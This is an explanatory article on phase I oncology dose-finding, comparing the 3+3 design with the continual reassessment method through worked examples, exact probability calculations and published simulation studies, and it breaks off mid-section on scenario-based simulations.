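# The 3+3 design and the continual reassessment method compared: simulation and trial evidence, and its bearing on AI scaling

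## How the two designs choose a dose

A phase I cancer trial is usually the first in which people receive a new drug. It enrolls a few dozen patients, most of them with cancers that have progressed despite standard treatment. Investigators give the first patients a low dose extrapolated from animal studies, then raise it in steps for later patients to find the highest dose that people can tolerate. Phase II trials then test that dose for benefit.

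The 3+3 design and the continual reassessment method (CRM) each determine which dose the next patients get and which dose the investigators recommend at the end of the trial. Under the 3+3, investigators treat patients in threes and raise the dose, repeat it or stop according to how many patients have a severe side effect at the current dose. Under the CRM, a statistician fits a curve relating dose to the risk of such a side effect, refits it to all the data whenever new results arrive, and uses the curve to choose the next dose.

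The 3+3, a counting rule, is the older design. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, trace it to a book chapter that came out of a clinical pharmacology course in Brussels in May 1972. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990) introduced the CRM in a *Biometrics* paper, *Continual reassessment method*. Trialists still use the 3+3 despite decades of criticism from statisticians. In their review, *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026) report that it accounted for 73.9 percent of oncology phase I trials from 2020 to 2022, and for 40 percent of industry protocols published from 2021 to 2024. The next most common design in those protocols, at 32 percent, was the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), which compares the observed rate of severe side effects at the current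 dose with limits computed beforehand.

### Toxicity, the target and the maximum tolerated dose

Both designs choose a dose by recording whether each patient has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), a side effect severe enough to count against a dose. The protocol lists in advance what qualifies, usually for the first cycle of treatment only. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of the drug rViscumin in solid tumours. A DLT in that trial was any blood-related side effect of grade 4, or any other side effect of grade 3 or above, except nausea, vomiting and fever that doctors could quickly control. Even with such a definition, the classification of a side effect can change. The trial's safety committee first counted a case of severe weakness as a DLT, then reversed that decision because the weakness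 had resolved on the same day.

The target toxicity rate is the share of patients that investigators will accept having a DLT. Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu (2009), in *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials*, give a typical range of 20 to 33 percent, and some trials have gone as high as 40 percent. The choice depends on the disease, what other treatments remain, and how severe the listed toxicities are.

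The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) depends on the target probability of a DLT, θ. Let R(d) be the true probability of a DLT at dose d, which rises with each dose. *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (O'Quigley and Conaway, 2010) defines the MTD as the dose on the trial's list for which |R(d) − θ| is smallest. Each patient can be pictured as having a threshold, the lowest dose at which he or she would have a DLT, so R(d) is the share of patients whose threshold is at or below d. With a target of 0.25, the MTD is the listed dose at which the share of patients who would have a DLT is closest to a quarter.

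Usage outside the statistical literature is looser. Le Tourneau and colleagues note that American trials have defined the MTD as the highest dose at which no more than 33 percent of patients have a DLT, while European and Japanese trials have defined it as the lowest dose at which 33 percent or more do, and then recommended the dose below it. Statisticians also use a stricter variant, in which the true DLT rate at the MTD can't exceed the target. Suppose the target is 0.25 and two neighbouring doses have true rates of 0.18 and 0.28. The nearest-rate definition picks the higher dose and the stricter one picks the lower, so whether a patient given the higher dose received the right amount or too much depends on the definition.

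Oncologists accept a DLT in every fourth or fifth patient because they assume that benefit rises along with toxicity. Classic, cell-killing chemotherapy tends to do more against the tumour as the dose goes up, just as it does more harm, so they have used toxicity as a sign that the dose is high enough to work. O'Quigley and Conaway write that where no toxic effects appear at all, one would not expect a therapeutic effect either. A patient treated far below the MTD then bears the burdens of a trial with little prospect of benefit, and a recommended dose that is too low reduces the benefit for everyone treated later. O'Quigley and Conaway also hold that the standard designs err more often by treating patients at too low a dose than at too high a one.

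The assumption has since weakened. The FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), a guidance document from the US drug regulator, ties the search for the MTD to chemotherapies with steep dose-response curves and to a time when patients had no effective alternatives. Most modern cancer drugs target a particular molecular pathway, patients may take them for months or years, and a dose below the MTD may work as well against the tumour with fewer side effects. In a comparison of designs, "underdosed" means only that the patient got less than the MTD, and for these drugs such a dose need not be medically too low.

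### The 3+3 rules

The investigators fix a list of doses before the trial. By custom, the percentage increase from one dose to the next shrinks as the dose rises. The first increase doubles the dose, the next three add 67, 50 and 40 percent, and each later one adds about a third.

1. Treat three patients and observe them through the first cycle.
2. If none of the three has a DLT, go up one dose and treat three new patients there.
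3. If one of the three has a DLT, treat three more patients at the same dose. If the count stays at one of six, go up one dose. If it reaches two or more of six, stop escalating.
4. If two or three of the first three have a DLT, stop escalating.

In the 3+3 design, the decision depends on the number of patients treated as well as the proportion who have a DLT. One DLT in three patients and two in six are both 33 percent, but investigators treat more patients at the same dose after the first result and stop escalating after the second.

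The next step after escalation stops depends on the version of the design. Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016) describe the two common versions in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*. In the version without de-escalation, the trial ends and the MTD is the dose immediately below the one that failed, even if only three patients have taken it. In the version with de-escalation, the investigators first bring the lower dose up to six patients, if it does not already have six. If no more than one of the six has a DLT, that dose is the MTD. If two or more do, the investigators go down another level and repeat the check. Jaki and colleagues mention another convention, in which the MTD can be the dose at which the trial stopped, depending on how frequent and severe the toxicities were in the last group. A published result for "the 3+3" is therefore hard to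 interpret without knowing which version the study used.

The 3+3 rules don't specify a target DLT rate, although their counts imply one. Each decision uses only the patients at the current dose, so the next step would be the same whether nine or ninety patients had been treated at lower doses without a DLT. The rules also determine the size of the trial, which can range from three to thirty patients with five doses. If the lowest dose fails, the trial ends without an MTD.

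The 3+3 design is simple enough for investigators to run without a statistician, and every clinician on the team can see why the dose did or did not go up. Le Tourneau and colleagues consider it simple and safe, but note that many patients receive low doses during escalation.

### The CRM as an algorithm

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher started from the conflict between experimenting on patients and treating them. They argued that a phase I trial should look for the dose with the target rate of toxicity, and that the full shape of the dose-toxicity curve is of little interest. The continual reassessment method, which is usually Bayesian, therefore gives each patient the dose that all the evidence so far suggests is closest to the target, so the trial and the patient's treatment have the same goal.

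1. Choose the doses, the target rate and the number of patients. For each dose, write down a guess at its DLT rate. These guesses, which must rise with dose, form the skeleton.
2. Choose a curve with one adjustable number. In the power model, the DLT rate at dose i is sᵢᵃ, the skeleton rate sᵢ raised to the power a. When a is 1 the curve equals the skeleton. A larger a lowers the rate at every dose, and a smaller one raises it.
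3. Give each possible value of a a weight, the prior, to express how plausible it is before the trial.
4. Treat a patient or a small group. Multiply the weight of each a by the probability of the observed outcomes under that a, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
5. At each dose, average the DLT rate over the new weights. Give the next patients the dose whose average is nearest the target.
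6. Repeat the last two steps until the planned number of patients is reached. The dose that the next patient would have received is the recommended MTD.

Because a single parameter sets the entire curve, an outcome at any dose changes the estimate at all of them. Patients at one dose therefore provide information about the others. The one-parameter curve is also the assumption most open to criticism, since a drug's true toxicity curve may not belong to the chosen family. O'Quigley and Conaway argue that the curve only has to be flexible enough to fit well at and near the MTD, because the trial gathers most of its patients there and nobody uses the estimates further away. Wheeler and colleagues compare this with two-parameter curves, which describe the whole dose-toxicity relationship better but can take longer to reach the MTD. The one-parameter curve escalates faster, at a higher risk of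 DLTs for the participants.

The skeleton comes from earlier studies, clinical judgment, or a calculation based on the target rate and the range around it that clinicians would tolerate. Spacing its guesses too closely slows the escalation, and spacing them too far apart makes it hard for the method to settle on the right dose.

Trialists rarely run the 1990 procedure unmodified. It gave the first patient the dose the investigators already believed to be the MTD, but most later trials start lower, often at the lowest dose. Many also forbid skipping untried doses. Wheeler and colleagues describe a leukaemia trial of semi-synthetic homoharringtonine that shows why. The trial had five doses, from 0.5 to 6 mg/m² a day, and a target DLT rate of 33 percent. After three patients had taken the lowest dose without a DLT, the model's recommendation for the next three was the highest dose. The investigators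 gave them 3 mg/m² instead. Twelve of the trial's eighteen patients received 5 mg/m², four of those twelve had DLTs, and that dose became the MTD.

The investigators' refusal was consistent with how trialists use the method. A committee of clinicians and researchers reviews the model's estimates and may choose another dose, for instance because of side effects that fall short of a DLT. Trial teams can also make the rules more cautious. They may choose the dose whose estimated DLT rate is closest to the target without exceeding it, which makes overdoses rarer but slows dose escalation. They may also stop early if there is a high probability, such as 90 percent, that even the lowest dose is too toxic. Teams can choose the group size too. Treating one patient at a time makes the best use of the data, while groups of two or three shorten the trial.

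Another version uses no prior and estimates the parameter a by maximum likelihood. It cannot begin until at least one patient has had a DLT and at least one has not, because until a patient has a DLT, the best-fitting curve puts the risk at zero for every dose. These trials therefore start by escalating the dose step by step and switch to the model at the first DLT.

### One set of data, two recommendations

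An invented trial shows where the two designs differ. It has five doses, a target of 0.25 and a skeleton of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.55. To keep the arithmetic short, the power a can take only three values, 0.5, 1 and 2, each with a prior weight of one third. In a real trial, a would vary continuously and integrals would replace the sums below. Three patients are treated at each of doses 1, 2 and 3, and none has a DLT. At dose 4, one of the first three patients has a DLT, and so does one of the next three, for a total of two in six.

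Under the 3+3 design, investigators stop escalating if two of the six patients at dose 4 have dose-limiting toxicities. They reject dose 4 and return to dose 3, where they have treated three patients. In the version without de-escalation, they immediately declare dose 3 the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), while in the version with de-escalation they first treat three more patients at that dose.

For the CRM, the probability of the data under a given a is a product with one factor per patient: the DLT rate for each patient who had a DLT, and one minus the rate for each who did not. With a = 1 the rates are those of the skeleton, and the product is

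0.95³ × 0.90³ × 0.75³ × 0.40² × 0.60⁴ = 0.857 × 0.729 × 0.422 × 0.160 × 0.130 = 0.0055.

The same calculation with a = 0.5 gives 0.00014, and with a = 2 it gives 0.0101. The three products sum to 0.0157. Because the prior weights were equal, each new weight is the corresponding product divided by this sum.

| Power a | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 | Probability of the data | New weight |
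|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.316 | 0.500 | 0.632 | 0.742 | 0.00014 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.00547 | 0.348 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.160 | 0.303 | 0.01011 | 0.643 |
| Weighted average | 0.021 | 0.044 | 0.132 | 0.248 | 0.392 | | |

The bottom row shows the estimates. At dose 4, for example, the estimate is 0.009 × 0.632 + 0.348 × 0.400 + 0.643 × 0.160 = 0.248. The estimates at doses 3 and 5 are about 0.13 and 0.39. Dose 4 is almost exactly on target, so the next patients receive it. To save computation, the original 1990 paper put the average value of a into the curve instead of averaging the rates. Here the average a is 1.64, which gives an estimate of 0.22 at dose 4 and leads to the same decision.

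A CRM trial that also starts at dose 1, treats patients in threes and never skips a dose would give the first fifteen patients the same doses. After three patients, the estimated DLT probability is nearest the target at dose 3, and after six it is nearest at dose 4, but the trial moves up only one dose each time because it can't skip any. After nine patients, dose 4 is still nearest the target and is now the next dose up, so the trial moves to it. After the first DLT at dose 4, the estimate there is 0.24, and the trial stays at that dose. The two designs first differ in the dose they give the sixteenth patient.

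The designs disagree because of the nine patients treated at doses 1 to 3 without a DLT. Those patients make the gentle curve, a = 2, much more credible, and on that curve the DLT rate at dose 4 is only 0.16. If the statistician left them out and updated the same prior only on the two DLTs in six patients at dose 4, the estimates would be 0.24 at dose 3 and 0.37 at dose 4, and the CRM would also go down to dose 3. Whether the CRM's reasoning is sound depends on whether toxicity rises with dose as the model assumes. If the true curve were flat up to dose 3 and steep after it, the results at the lower doses would be almost no evidence about dose 4, but they would still lower the CRM's estimate for that dose and keep patients there.

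Whether the CRM keeps patients at dose 4 depends on the next results. Wheeler and colleagues recommend that trial teams work out the model's recommendation beforehand for each possible result in the next group. In this example, if none or one of the next three patients at dose 4 has a DLT, the trial stays at that dose. If two or three do, the trial moves down; with two, the estimated DLT risks become 0.20 at dose 3 and 0.34 at dose 4. The CRM recommendation can change until the trial reaches its planned number of patients, whereas the 3+3 decision to abandon dose 4 is final after six patients.

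The results from the fifteen patients do not show which recommendation is right, either. Jaki and colleagues calculate that the 95 percent confidence interval for the true DLT rate runs from 4.3 to 77.7 percent when two of six patients have a DLT, and from 0.8 to 90.6 percent when one of three does. The true rate at dose 4 could therefore be well below the target or far above it. If it is 25 percent, the 3+3 has discarded the best dose on the list; if it is 45 percent, the CRM is about to expose more patients to a dose that is too toxic. A single trial cannot settle which procedure is better. That requires comparing how often each goes wrong over many trials in which the correct dose is known.

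### How a simulation measures a design

Nobody knows the true maximum tolerated dose (MTD) of a real drug, so nobody can be certain whether a real trial chose the right dose. In a simulation, the statistician sets the true MTD and can check whether a design finds it.

1. Write down a scenario: a true DLT rate for each dose. Together with the target, it fixes which dose is the MTD.
2. Run a trial on paper. When the design assigns a patient to a dose with a true rate of 0.20, a random number generator returns a DLT with probability 0.20. The design receives the outcome, never the rate, and assigns the next patient.
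3. When the trial ends, record the dose it recommends and how many patients it treated at each dose.
4. Repeat several thousand times, then start again with another scenario or another design.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials for each combination of rule-based design and toxicity curve. At that number, chance rarely moves a reported percentage by more than about one point, so a gap of several points between two designs is due to the designs and the scenario rather than chance. The rules of the 3+3 are simple enough that one can also compute its probabilities exactly.

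Running more simulations does not correct for badly chosen scenarios. Wheeler and colleagues advise trial teams to include a scenario for each dose in which that dose is the MTD, one in which even the lowest dose is too toxic, one in which the highest dose is still below the MTD, and any others that clinicians find plausible. They also recommend a few unlikely scenarios, such as one in which the risk is very low at the first doses and then jumps suddenly.

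The records give a design's operating characteristics, which describe how it behaves over many repeated trials. These include average trial size and the number of DLTs, but the comparison between the 3+3 and the CRM relies mostly on three other measures.

The correct selection rate is the share of simulated trials that end by recommending the true MTD. It matters to future patients, who will receive the dose the trial recommends. Recommending too high a dose lowers the rate as much as recommending too low a dose, so a careful study also reports how often each error occurs.

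A patient is overdosed if they receive a dose above the true MTD during the trial, and underdosed if they receive a dose below it. Neither measure directly counts side effects, since most overdosed patients may well not have a DLT, and some patients at or below the MTD will have one. The two measures also can't be worked out from the correct selection rate, because a design can find the right dose after treating most of its patients at the wrong ones.

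Studies report overdosing and underdosing either as a share of all patients or as an average count per trial, and the two can give different impressions. In one scenario from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the true toxicity rates at the first four doses are 0.01, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.71, so the third dose is the MTD for a target of 0.20. The 3+3 without de-escalation treated 13.1 patients on average, 18.3 percent of them above the MTD. With de-escalation it treated 15.5 patients, 15.7 percent of them above the MTD. The share is lower with de-escalation, but both versions overdose about 2.4 patients per trial. De-escalation begins only after escalation has ended, so it lowers the share by adding patients at lower doses, not by preventing overdoses. Shares can also mislead when comparing the 3+3, whose size varies from trial to trial, with a CRM trial whose size is fixed in advance, because a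 larger trial can overdose a smaller share of its patients but more patients in total.

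## What exact calculation shows about the 3+3 design

The 3+3 rules determine what happens after each count of DLTs, so a trial with five doses and no de-escalation can unfold in only 187 ways. If we assume a true DLT rate for each dose, we can calculate the probability of each one and add the probabilities of those that end in the same recommendation. *What Were They Thinking?* (2020), a paper on the pharmacological assumptions implicit in choosing a 3+3 design, uses this method to avoid Monte Carlo error, the chance variation in simulated results.

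### The probability of escalating

Let p be the true DLT rate at the current dose and q = 1 − p the chance that a patient there has no DLT. Investigators go up a dose in two cases. In one, none of the first three patients has a DLT, which has probability q³. In the other, exactly one of the first three has a DLT and none of the next three does. Any of the three patients could be the one with the DLT, so this has probability 3pq² × q³, or 3pq⁵. The total, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also give, is

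probability of escalating = q³ + 3pq⁵.

| True DLT rate | No DLT in three | One in three, then none in three | Escalate | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.729 | 0.177 | 0.906 | 0.094 |
| 0.20 | 0.512 | 0.197 | 0.709 | 0.291 |
| 0.25 | 0.422 | 0.178 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 0.30 | 0.343 | 0.151 | 0.494 | 0.506 |
| 0.40 | 0.216 | 0.093 | 0.309 | 0.691 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 0.828 |

An ideal rule would almost always escalate when a dose's DLT rate is below the target and almost never when it is above. Under the 3+3 design, the chance of escalating falls only gradually as the DLT rate rises. At a dose with a 10 percent rate, well below the usual targets, about one trial in eleven stops escalating. At 30 percent, the chance of escalating is still close to one half, as Cui (2026) observes in *The Statistical Compass*. At 40 percent, nearly a third of trials still go higher. Much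 of this imprecision comes from basing each decision on three or six patients.

The table also shows a limit on the design's accuracy. Without de-escalation, a dose can become the MTD only if the trial escalates past it or, for the highest dose, if it passes the same test. A dose with a true DLT rate of 25 percent therefore cannot be recommended in more than 60 percent of trials, even if every lower dose is harmless and the next one up causes a DLT in every patient. For a dose with a true rate of 33 percent, the limit is 43 percent.

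### A five-dose trial

Real trials fall short of the ceiling because the other doses also matter. Suppose a drug has five doses with true DLT rates of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.60, and the target is 0.25, so that dose 3 is the MTD. To recommend dose 3 without de-escalation, a trial has to pass doses 1, 2 and 3 and then stop at dose 4:

0.973 × 0.906 × 0.600 × 0.691 = 0.365.

The same multiplication gives the chance of every other result. The last column of the table below shows the chances for the version with de-escalation, which requires six patients at the recommended dose.

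| Dose | True DLT rate | Trials reaching the dose | Chance of passing it | Recommended, no de-escalation | Recommended, with de-escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 100% | 97.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 97.3% | 90.6% | 35.3% | 38.8% |
| 3 (MTD) | 0.25 | 88.2% | 60.0% | 36.5% | 36.0% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 52.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 16.4% | 8.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

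Without de-escalation, the trial recommends the right dose 37 percent of the time, a lower dose or none 47 percent of the time, and a higher dose 16 percent of the time. It therefore errs too low almost three times as often as too high.

The imbalance arises because a trial that escalates past an overly toxic dose by chance will probably stop at the next dose, which is even more toxic. A trial that stops by chance at a tolerable dose cannot resume escalation, and each dose on the way up is another opportunity for this mistake. Here 12 percent of trials end before anyone has taken dose 3. Most of the mistaken stops happen at the MTD itself, which is rejected by 40 percent of the trials that reach it.

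De-escalation does not stop the design from recommending too low a dose, because treating more patients at a lower dose can only confirm that dose or lower the recommendation further. With de-escalation, the chance of recommending too high a dose falls from 16 to 13 percent, the chance of recommending too low a dose or none rises from 47 to 52 percent, and accuracy hardly changes. Dose 2, at which only one patient in ten would have a DLT, becomes the most common recommendation.

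By the same probabilities, a dose that the trial reaches gets 3 + 9pq² patients on average, because a second group of three follows the first with probability 3pq². Weighting these averages by the chance of reaching each dose and adding them gives 13.7 patients per trial without de-escalation. Of these, 7.0 receive less than the MTD, 3.8 receive it and 2.9 receive more, so about half are underdosed even though the trial starts only two levels below the MTD. An average of 2.8 patients per trial have a DLT.

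### Storer's analysis of the traditional design

Storer (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Phase I Clinical Trials*, did this kind of calculation with a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each step depends only on the current state. For the traditional design, a state consists of a dose and whether investigators are treating their first or second group at that dose, and one more state represents a stopped trial. The probabilities of moving between states are binomial, like those above. Raising the matrix of these probabilities to the power n gives the chance of being at each dose after n groups.

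Storer defined the MTD as the dose at which 33 percent of patients would have a DLT, whether or not the trial included that dose. He assumed three logistic curves, on which the log-odds of a DLT rise by a constant amount with each dose level. One, which he regarded as nearly ideal, was steep and had a starting dose close to the target. Another, which he thought more typical, was shallower and started several levels below the target. The hardest was shallow, with closely spaced doses and a real chance of a DLT at every dose. He concluded that nothing in the traditional rules makes a trial stop near a 33 percent DLT rate or any other particular rate.

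On the steep curve, the 33 percent point falls between two listed doses with true rates of 0.269 and 0.5. In Storer's calculation, 38.5 percent of trials stop at the lower dose and 40.4 percent at the higher. Storer counted the dose at which a trial stopped as its estimate of the MTD, and by that count the errors are split about evenly between too low and too high. Most users of the 3+3 instead recommend the dose below the one at which the trial stopped, so the even split does not describe their recommendations.

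The escalation formula reproduces both of his percentages if the trial starts at a dose with a rate of 0.119, one level below 0.269 on his curve. Under the usual convention, the 40.4 percent of trials that stop at the 0.5 dose recommend the 0.269 dose, the listed dose nearest the target. The 38.5 percent that stop at 0.269 recommend the starting dose, and a further 13 percent stop at the starting dose and recommend nothing. Only about 8 percent recommend a dose with a rate of 0.5 or more. So 51 percent of trials now recommend too low a dose or none, much as in the five-dose example.

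Storer proposed using the counting rule to collect data, then estimating the MTD by fitting a curve. The traditional 3+3 design is also poorly suited to this, because a finished trial often contains too little information to fit a model. In 5,000 simulated trials on the steep curve, only 31 percent produced data from which he could estimate a usable logistic curve, compared with 46.5 percent on the more typical curve. A rule that treated patients one at a time until the first DLT, then stepped down a dose and treated groups of three, gave a usable fit in 65 percent of trials on the steep curve. It used about 15 patients on average, compared with about 11 for the traditional design.

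### The toxicity rate that the rule in effect targets

One can find the target that the 3+3 rules imply by calculating the true DLT rate of the doses they tend to recommend. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2016) describe in *AplusB* how statisticians made such calculations routine. In 1999 Reiner, Paoletti and O'Quigley wrote a program that calculated the probability of each recommendation for trials of different lengths. In 2001 Lin and Shih derived formulas for a family of similar counting rules, with and without de-escalation, and Kang and Ahn published an algorithm for the exact distribution of the recommended dose. The *AplusB* web application lists all possible paths through a trial and uses them to compute all of these quantities.

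The expected toxicity level is the average true DLT rate of the recommended dose, weighted by the chance that the trial recommends each dose, given that it recommends one. In the five-dose example, it is 20.5 percent without de-escalation and 19.0 percent with it. Wheeler and colleagues obtained 19 or 20 percent in each of their three worked examples of the 3+3, and contrasted this with the 33 percent that people often assume.

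Other estimates are similar, though they do not all measure the same thing. Ivanova, in *Dose-Finding in Oncology*, puts the true rate at the dose the 3+3 most often selects between about 17 and 26 percent. Hather and Mackey (2008), in *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design*, collect several more estimates: 19 to 29 percent from Lin and Shih, who used three quite different toxicity curves, 20 to 25 percent from a later paper by Storer, and 23 to 28 percent from a review of 22 phase I studies. For the version with de-escalation, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues averaged over their three curves and got about 17 percent. About 20 percent is a fair summary, so a team willing to accept DLTs in a third of its patients should not expect the 3+3 to find the corresponding dose.

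The true DLT rate at the dose a 3+3 trial recommends may be much lower than 17 to 33 percent, the range that clinicians reasonably infer the design targets. They infer it from observed rates in a handful of patients, and the trial stops at the first group with too many DLTs. When a trial with de-escalation has found its MTD, at most one in six patients has had a DLT at the recommended dose, and at least one in three has had one at the dose above. Hather and Mackey show that this makes the 3+3 equivalent to isotonic regression, a standard statistical procedure that adjusts the observed rates as little as possible so that they never fall as the dose rises. For any limit from one sixth up to, but not including, one third, the 3+3 recommends the highest dose whose fitted rate does not exceed the limit. Because every limit in that range gives the same dose, the design appears to target the whole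 range.

Wheeler and colleagues define a design's tipping point as the true DLT rate at which escalating and not escalating are equally likely. By the escalation formula, it is 29.7 percent for the 3+3. They prove that, without de-escalation, the dose a trial is most likely to recommend never has a true rate above the tipping point. At a dose with a higher rate, a trial is more likely to stop than to escalate, and if it stops, it recommends the dose below. The lower dose is therefore recommended more often than the higher one.

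### Why the target moves with the list of doses

Each of these figures can change with the toxicity rates of the doses tested. The chance of recommending a dose depends on the toxicity rates at that dose, at all lower doses, and at the next higher dose, so the investigators' choice of doses affects the toxicity rate at which trials tend to end.

A small change in one rate shows this. One of the *AplusB* examples has four doses with true rates of 0.05, 0.10, 0.33 and 0.60. The first two rates match those in the five-dose trial, but the third is 33 percent instead of 25. The 3+3 design then recommends dose 2, which has a 10 percent rate, in half of all trials.

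Closer spacing lowers the recommendation further, even though a finer list of doses should let investigators come closer to the target. Suppose the investigators in the five-dose trial add four more doses, with true toxicity rates of 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The dose with a rate of 25 percent is still available, but a trial without de-escalation now recommends it only 15 percent of the time, down from 37 percent. The chance of ending at a lower dose or at none rises from 47 to 69 percent, and the expected toxicity level falls from 20.5 to 18.7 percent. Some of the new errors are small, since a fifth of trials recommend the dose with a 20 percent rate. *Target toxicity design for phase I dose finding* (2021) cites Reiner, Paoletti and O'Quigley for the finding that the 3+3 identifies the MTD in as few as 30 percent of trials, and this example shows that it can do worse when doses are closely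 spaced.

The effect is strongest where the toxicity curve flattens. Wheeler and colleagues tested a 3+3 design with de-escalation on six doses with toxicity rates of 0.06, 0.15, 0.29, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.35. For a target of 33 percent, the correct choice is dose 5, but the design recommends it in only 4 percent of trials. It recommends dose 2 most often, in 39 percent of trials. Only 19 percent of trials reach dose 5, because after passing doses 1 and 2 a trial has a roughly even chance of escalating at each of doses 3 and 4.

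Adding doses at the bottom of the list makes a 3+3 trial more likely to stop before reaching the MTD only if those doses cause some toxicity. If five doses with a 10 percent DLT rate lie below the MTD, 39 percent of trials stop before reaching it. If the rate is 1 percent, fewer than 1 percent of trials do. In simulations on a logistic curve, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues likewise found that starting three levels lower, at doses with DLT rates well under 1 percent, left the accuracy of the 3+3 at about 68 percent. However, the median trial grew from 12 to 21 people, and the share of patients who were underdosed rose from 50 to 71 percent.

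A higher starting dose can also shift the result upward. On Storer's shallow curve with closely spaced doses, the middle half of stopping doses had true toxicity rates between 0.148 and 0.269 when trials began at the lowest level, and between 0.269 and 0.378 when they began at the seventh. The drug, curve and counting rule were the same in both cases, so the difference came from removing six earlier chances to stop.

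Hather and Mackey calculated how badly the version with de-escalation can perform on the least favourable list of doses. The chance of recommending a dose with a DLT rate of at least v is greatest when all the doses below some level are harmless and every dose from that level up has a rate of exactly v. For v = 25 percent, the chance is at most 57 percent. Without de-escalation the bound is 60 percent, which is the probability of escalating at that rate, so going back to check the lower dose adds little protection in this worst case. Whether 57 percent is alarming depends on the target, since many trials are looking for a dose with a 25 percent rate. By the same formula, the chance of recommending a dose is at most 25 percent for rates of 40 percent or more, and at most 12 percent for rates of 50 percent or more. The 3+3 can therefore recommend a badly toxic dose even though its average target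 is low.

### What exact calculation leaves open

These results are exact for the assumed rates and the written rules, but real trials depart from both. Hather and Mackey, who argue that the 3+3 has served drug development relatively well, object that most comparisons fix all the doses in advance, whereas clinical investigators often prefer to fix only the first and choose later ones based on the toxicity they observe. Investigators also commonly treat another 12 to 18 patients at the chosen dose before designing a phase II trial, which gives them a chance to notice if it is too toxic. The calculations above include neither practice. How much these practices would improve the results is uncertain, and extra patients at a dose that is too low would not by themselves show what a higher dose would have done.

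A calculation for the 3+3 alone also cannot establish that another design is better. With fourteen patients and neighbouring doses whose true DLT rates are 10 and 40 percent, it is not obvious how much any method could improve on the 3+3's 37 percent chance of finding the right dose. A fair comparison requires running the other design on the same true rates. Storer's Markov chain can do this exactly for other counting rules, but the CRM is harder because its next dose depends on every earlier result. Eight groups of three patients can produce 65,536 sequences of DLT counts, and 24 patients treated one at a time can produce nearly 17 million sequences of outcomes. An exact calculation would have to refit the model along each sequence. Statisticians have mostly compared the two designs by simulation instead.

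## Simulations with chosen toxicity curves

In the simplest comparisons, statisticians run both designs on a few scenarios they choose. With so few scenarios, a reader can work out from the true DLT rates why a design did well or badly. But the statisticians decide where the MTD lies and how far apart the doses are, and both choices strongly affect the result.

### Eight scenarios with twenty patients

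Iasonos, Wilton and colleagues wrote *A comprehensive comparison of the continual reassessment method to the standard 3+3* (2008) to inform their institution's policy on phase I trial designs. They set a target DLT rate of 0.25 and simulated 1,000 trials of each design in each scenario. Each CRM trial treated 20 patients one at a time, starting at the dose whose DLT rate in the skeleton was closest to the target and never escalating by more than one level per step. They used the version of the 3+3 with de-escalation.

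| Scenario | True DLT rates in percent (MTD in bold) | MTD according to the skeleton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5, 10, 18, **22** | Dose 1 |
| 2 | 6, 9, 13, 16, **25** | Dose 3 |
| 3 | 6, 10, 15, 19, **28** | Dose 4 |
| 4 | 0.01, 0.25, 2, 6, 9, 12, 16, **25** | Dose 4 |
| 5 | 3.5, 4, 6, 8, 11, 15, 19, **24** | Dose 1 |
| 6 | 0.05, 0.4, 3, 6, 10, 19, **24**, 28 | Dose 6 |
| 7 | 10, **22**, 39, 50, 55, 59, 63, 71 | Dose 4 |
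| 8 | 0.3, 1, 9, **25**, 31, 36, 42, 56 | Dose 6 |

The skeleton indicated the wrong dose in all eight scenarios, so the CRM did not benefit from a correct initial guess. In scenario 5, the dose it indicated was seven levels too low.

The results below also include a version of the CRM that starts at the lowest dose, treats patients in groups of three, and does not end until at least six patients have been treated at the MTD. The trial sizes and DLT counts are medians.

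| Scenario | Correct: CRM | Correct: CRM in threes | Correct: 3+3 | Treated at MTD: CRM | Treated at MTD: 3+3 | DLTs: CRM / 3+3 | Patients: CRM / 3+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 61% | 39% | 44% | 18% | 3 / 2 | 20 / 18 |
| 2 | 67% | 69% | 33% | 55% | 16% | 4 / 2 | 20 / 18 |
| 3 | 57% | 63% | 26% | 54% | 13% | 5 / 3 | 20 / 18 |
| 4 | 61% | 65% | 32% | 46% | 11% | 4 / 3 | 20 / 27 |
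| 5 | 55% | 56% | 23% | 33% | 7% | 3 / 3 | 20 / 27 |
| 6 | 20% | 23% | 19% | 18% | 10% | 4 / 3 | 20 / 27 |
| 7 | 48% | 48% | 41% | 36% | 35% | 6 / 3 | 20 / 12 |
| 8 | 43% | 47% | 26% | 31% | 22% | 6 / 3 | 20 / 18 |

In scenarios 1 to 5, the CRM is more accurate than the 3+3 by 24 to 34 percentage points. In all five, the MTD is the highest dose, and many 3+3 trials stop before reaching it. By the escalation formula, only 61 percent of 3+3 trials reach dose 8 in scenario 4, and only 46 percent in scenario 5. Even if every trial that reached the top dose had recommended it, the 3+3 would still have been less accurate than the CRM in scenario 5.

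These five scenarios also favor any design that escalates readily. No dose is above the MTD, so a trial can't recommend too high a dose or overdose anyone, and a rule that always chose the top dose would be right 100 percent of the time. Scenario 8 is a better test because four of its eight doses are too toxic. The CRM's lead there is smaller, 43 percent against 26 percent, but still far larger than chance would produce in 1,000 trials.

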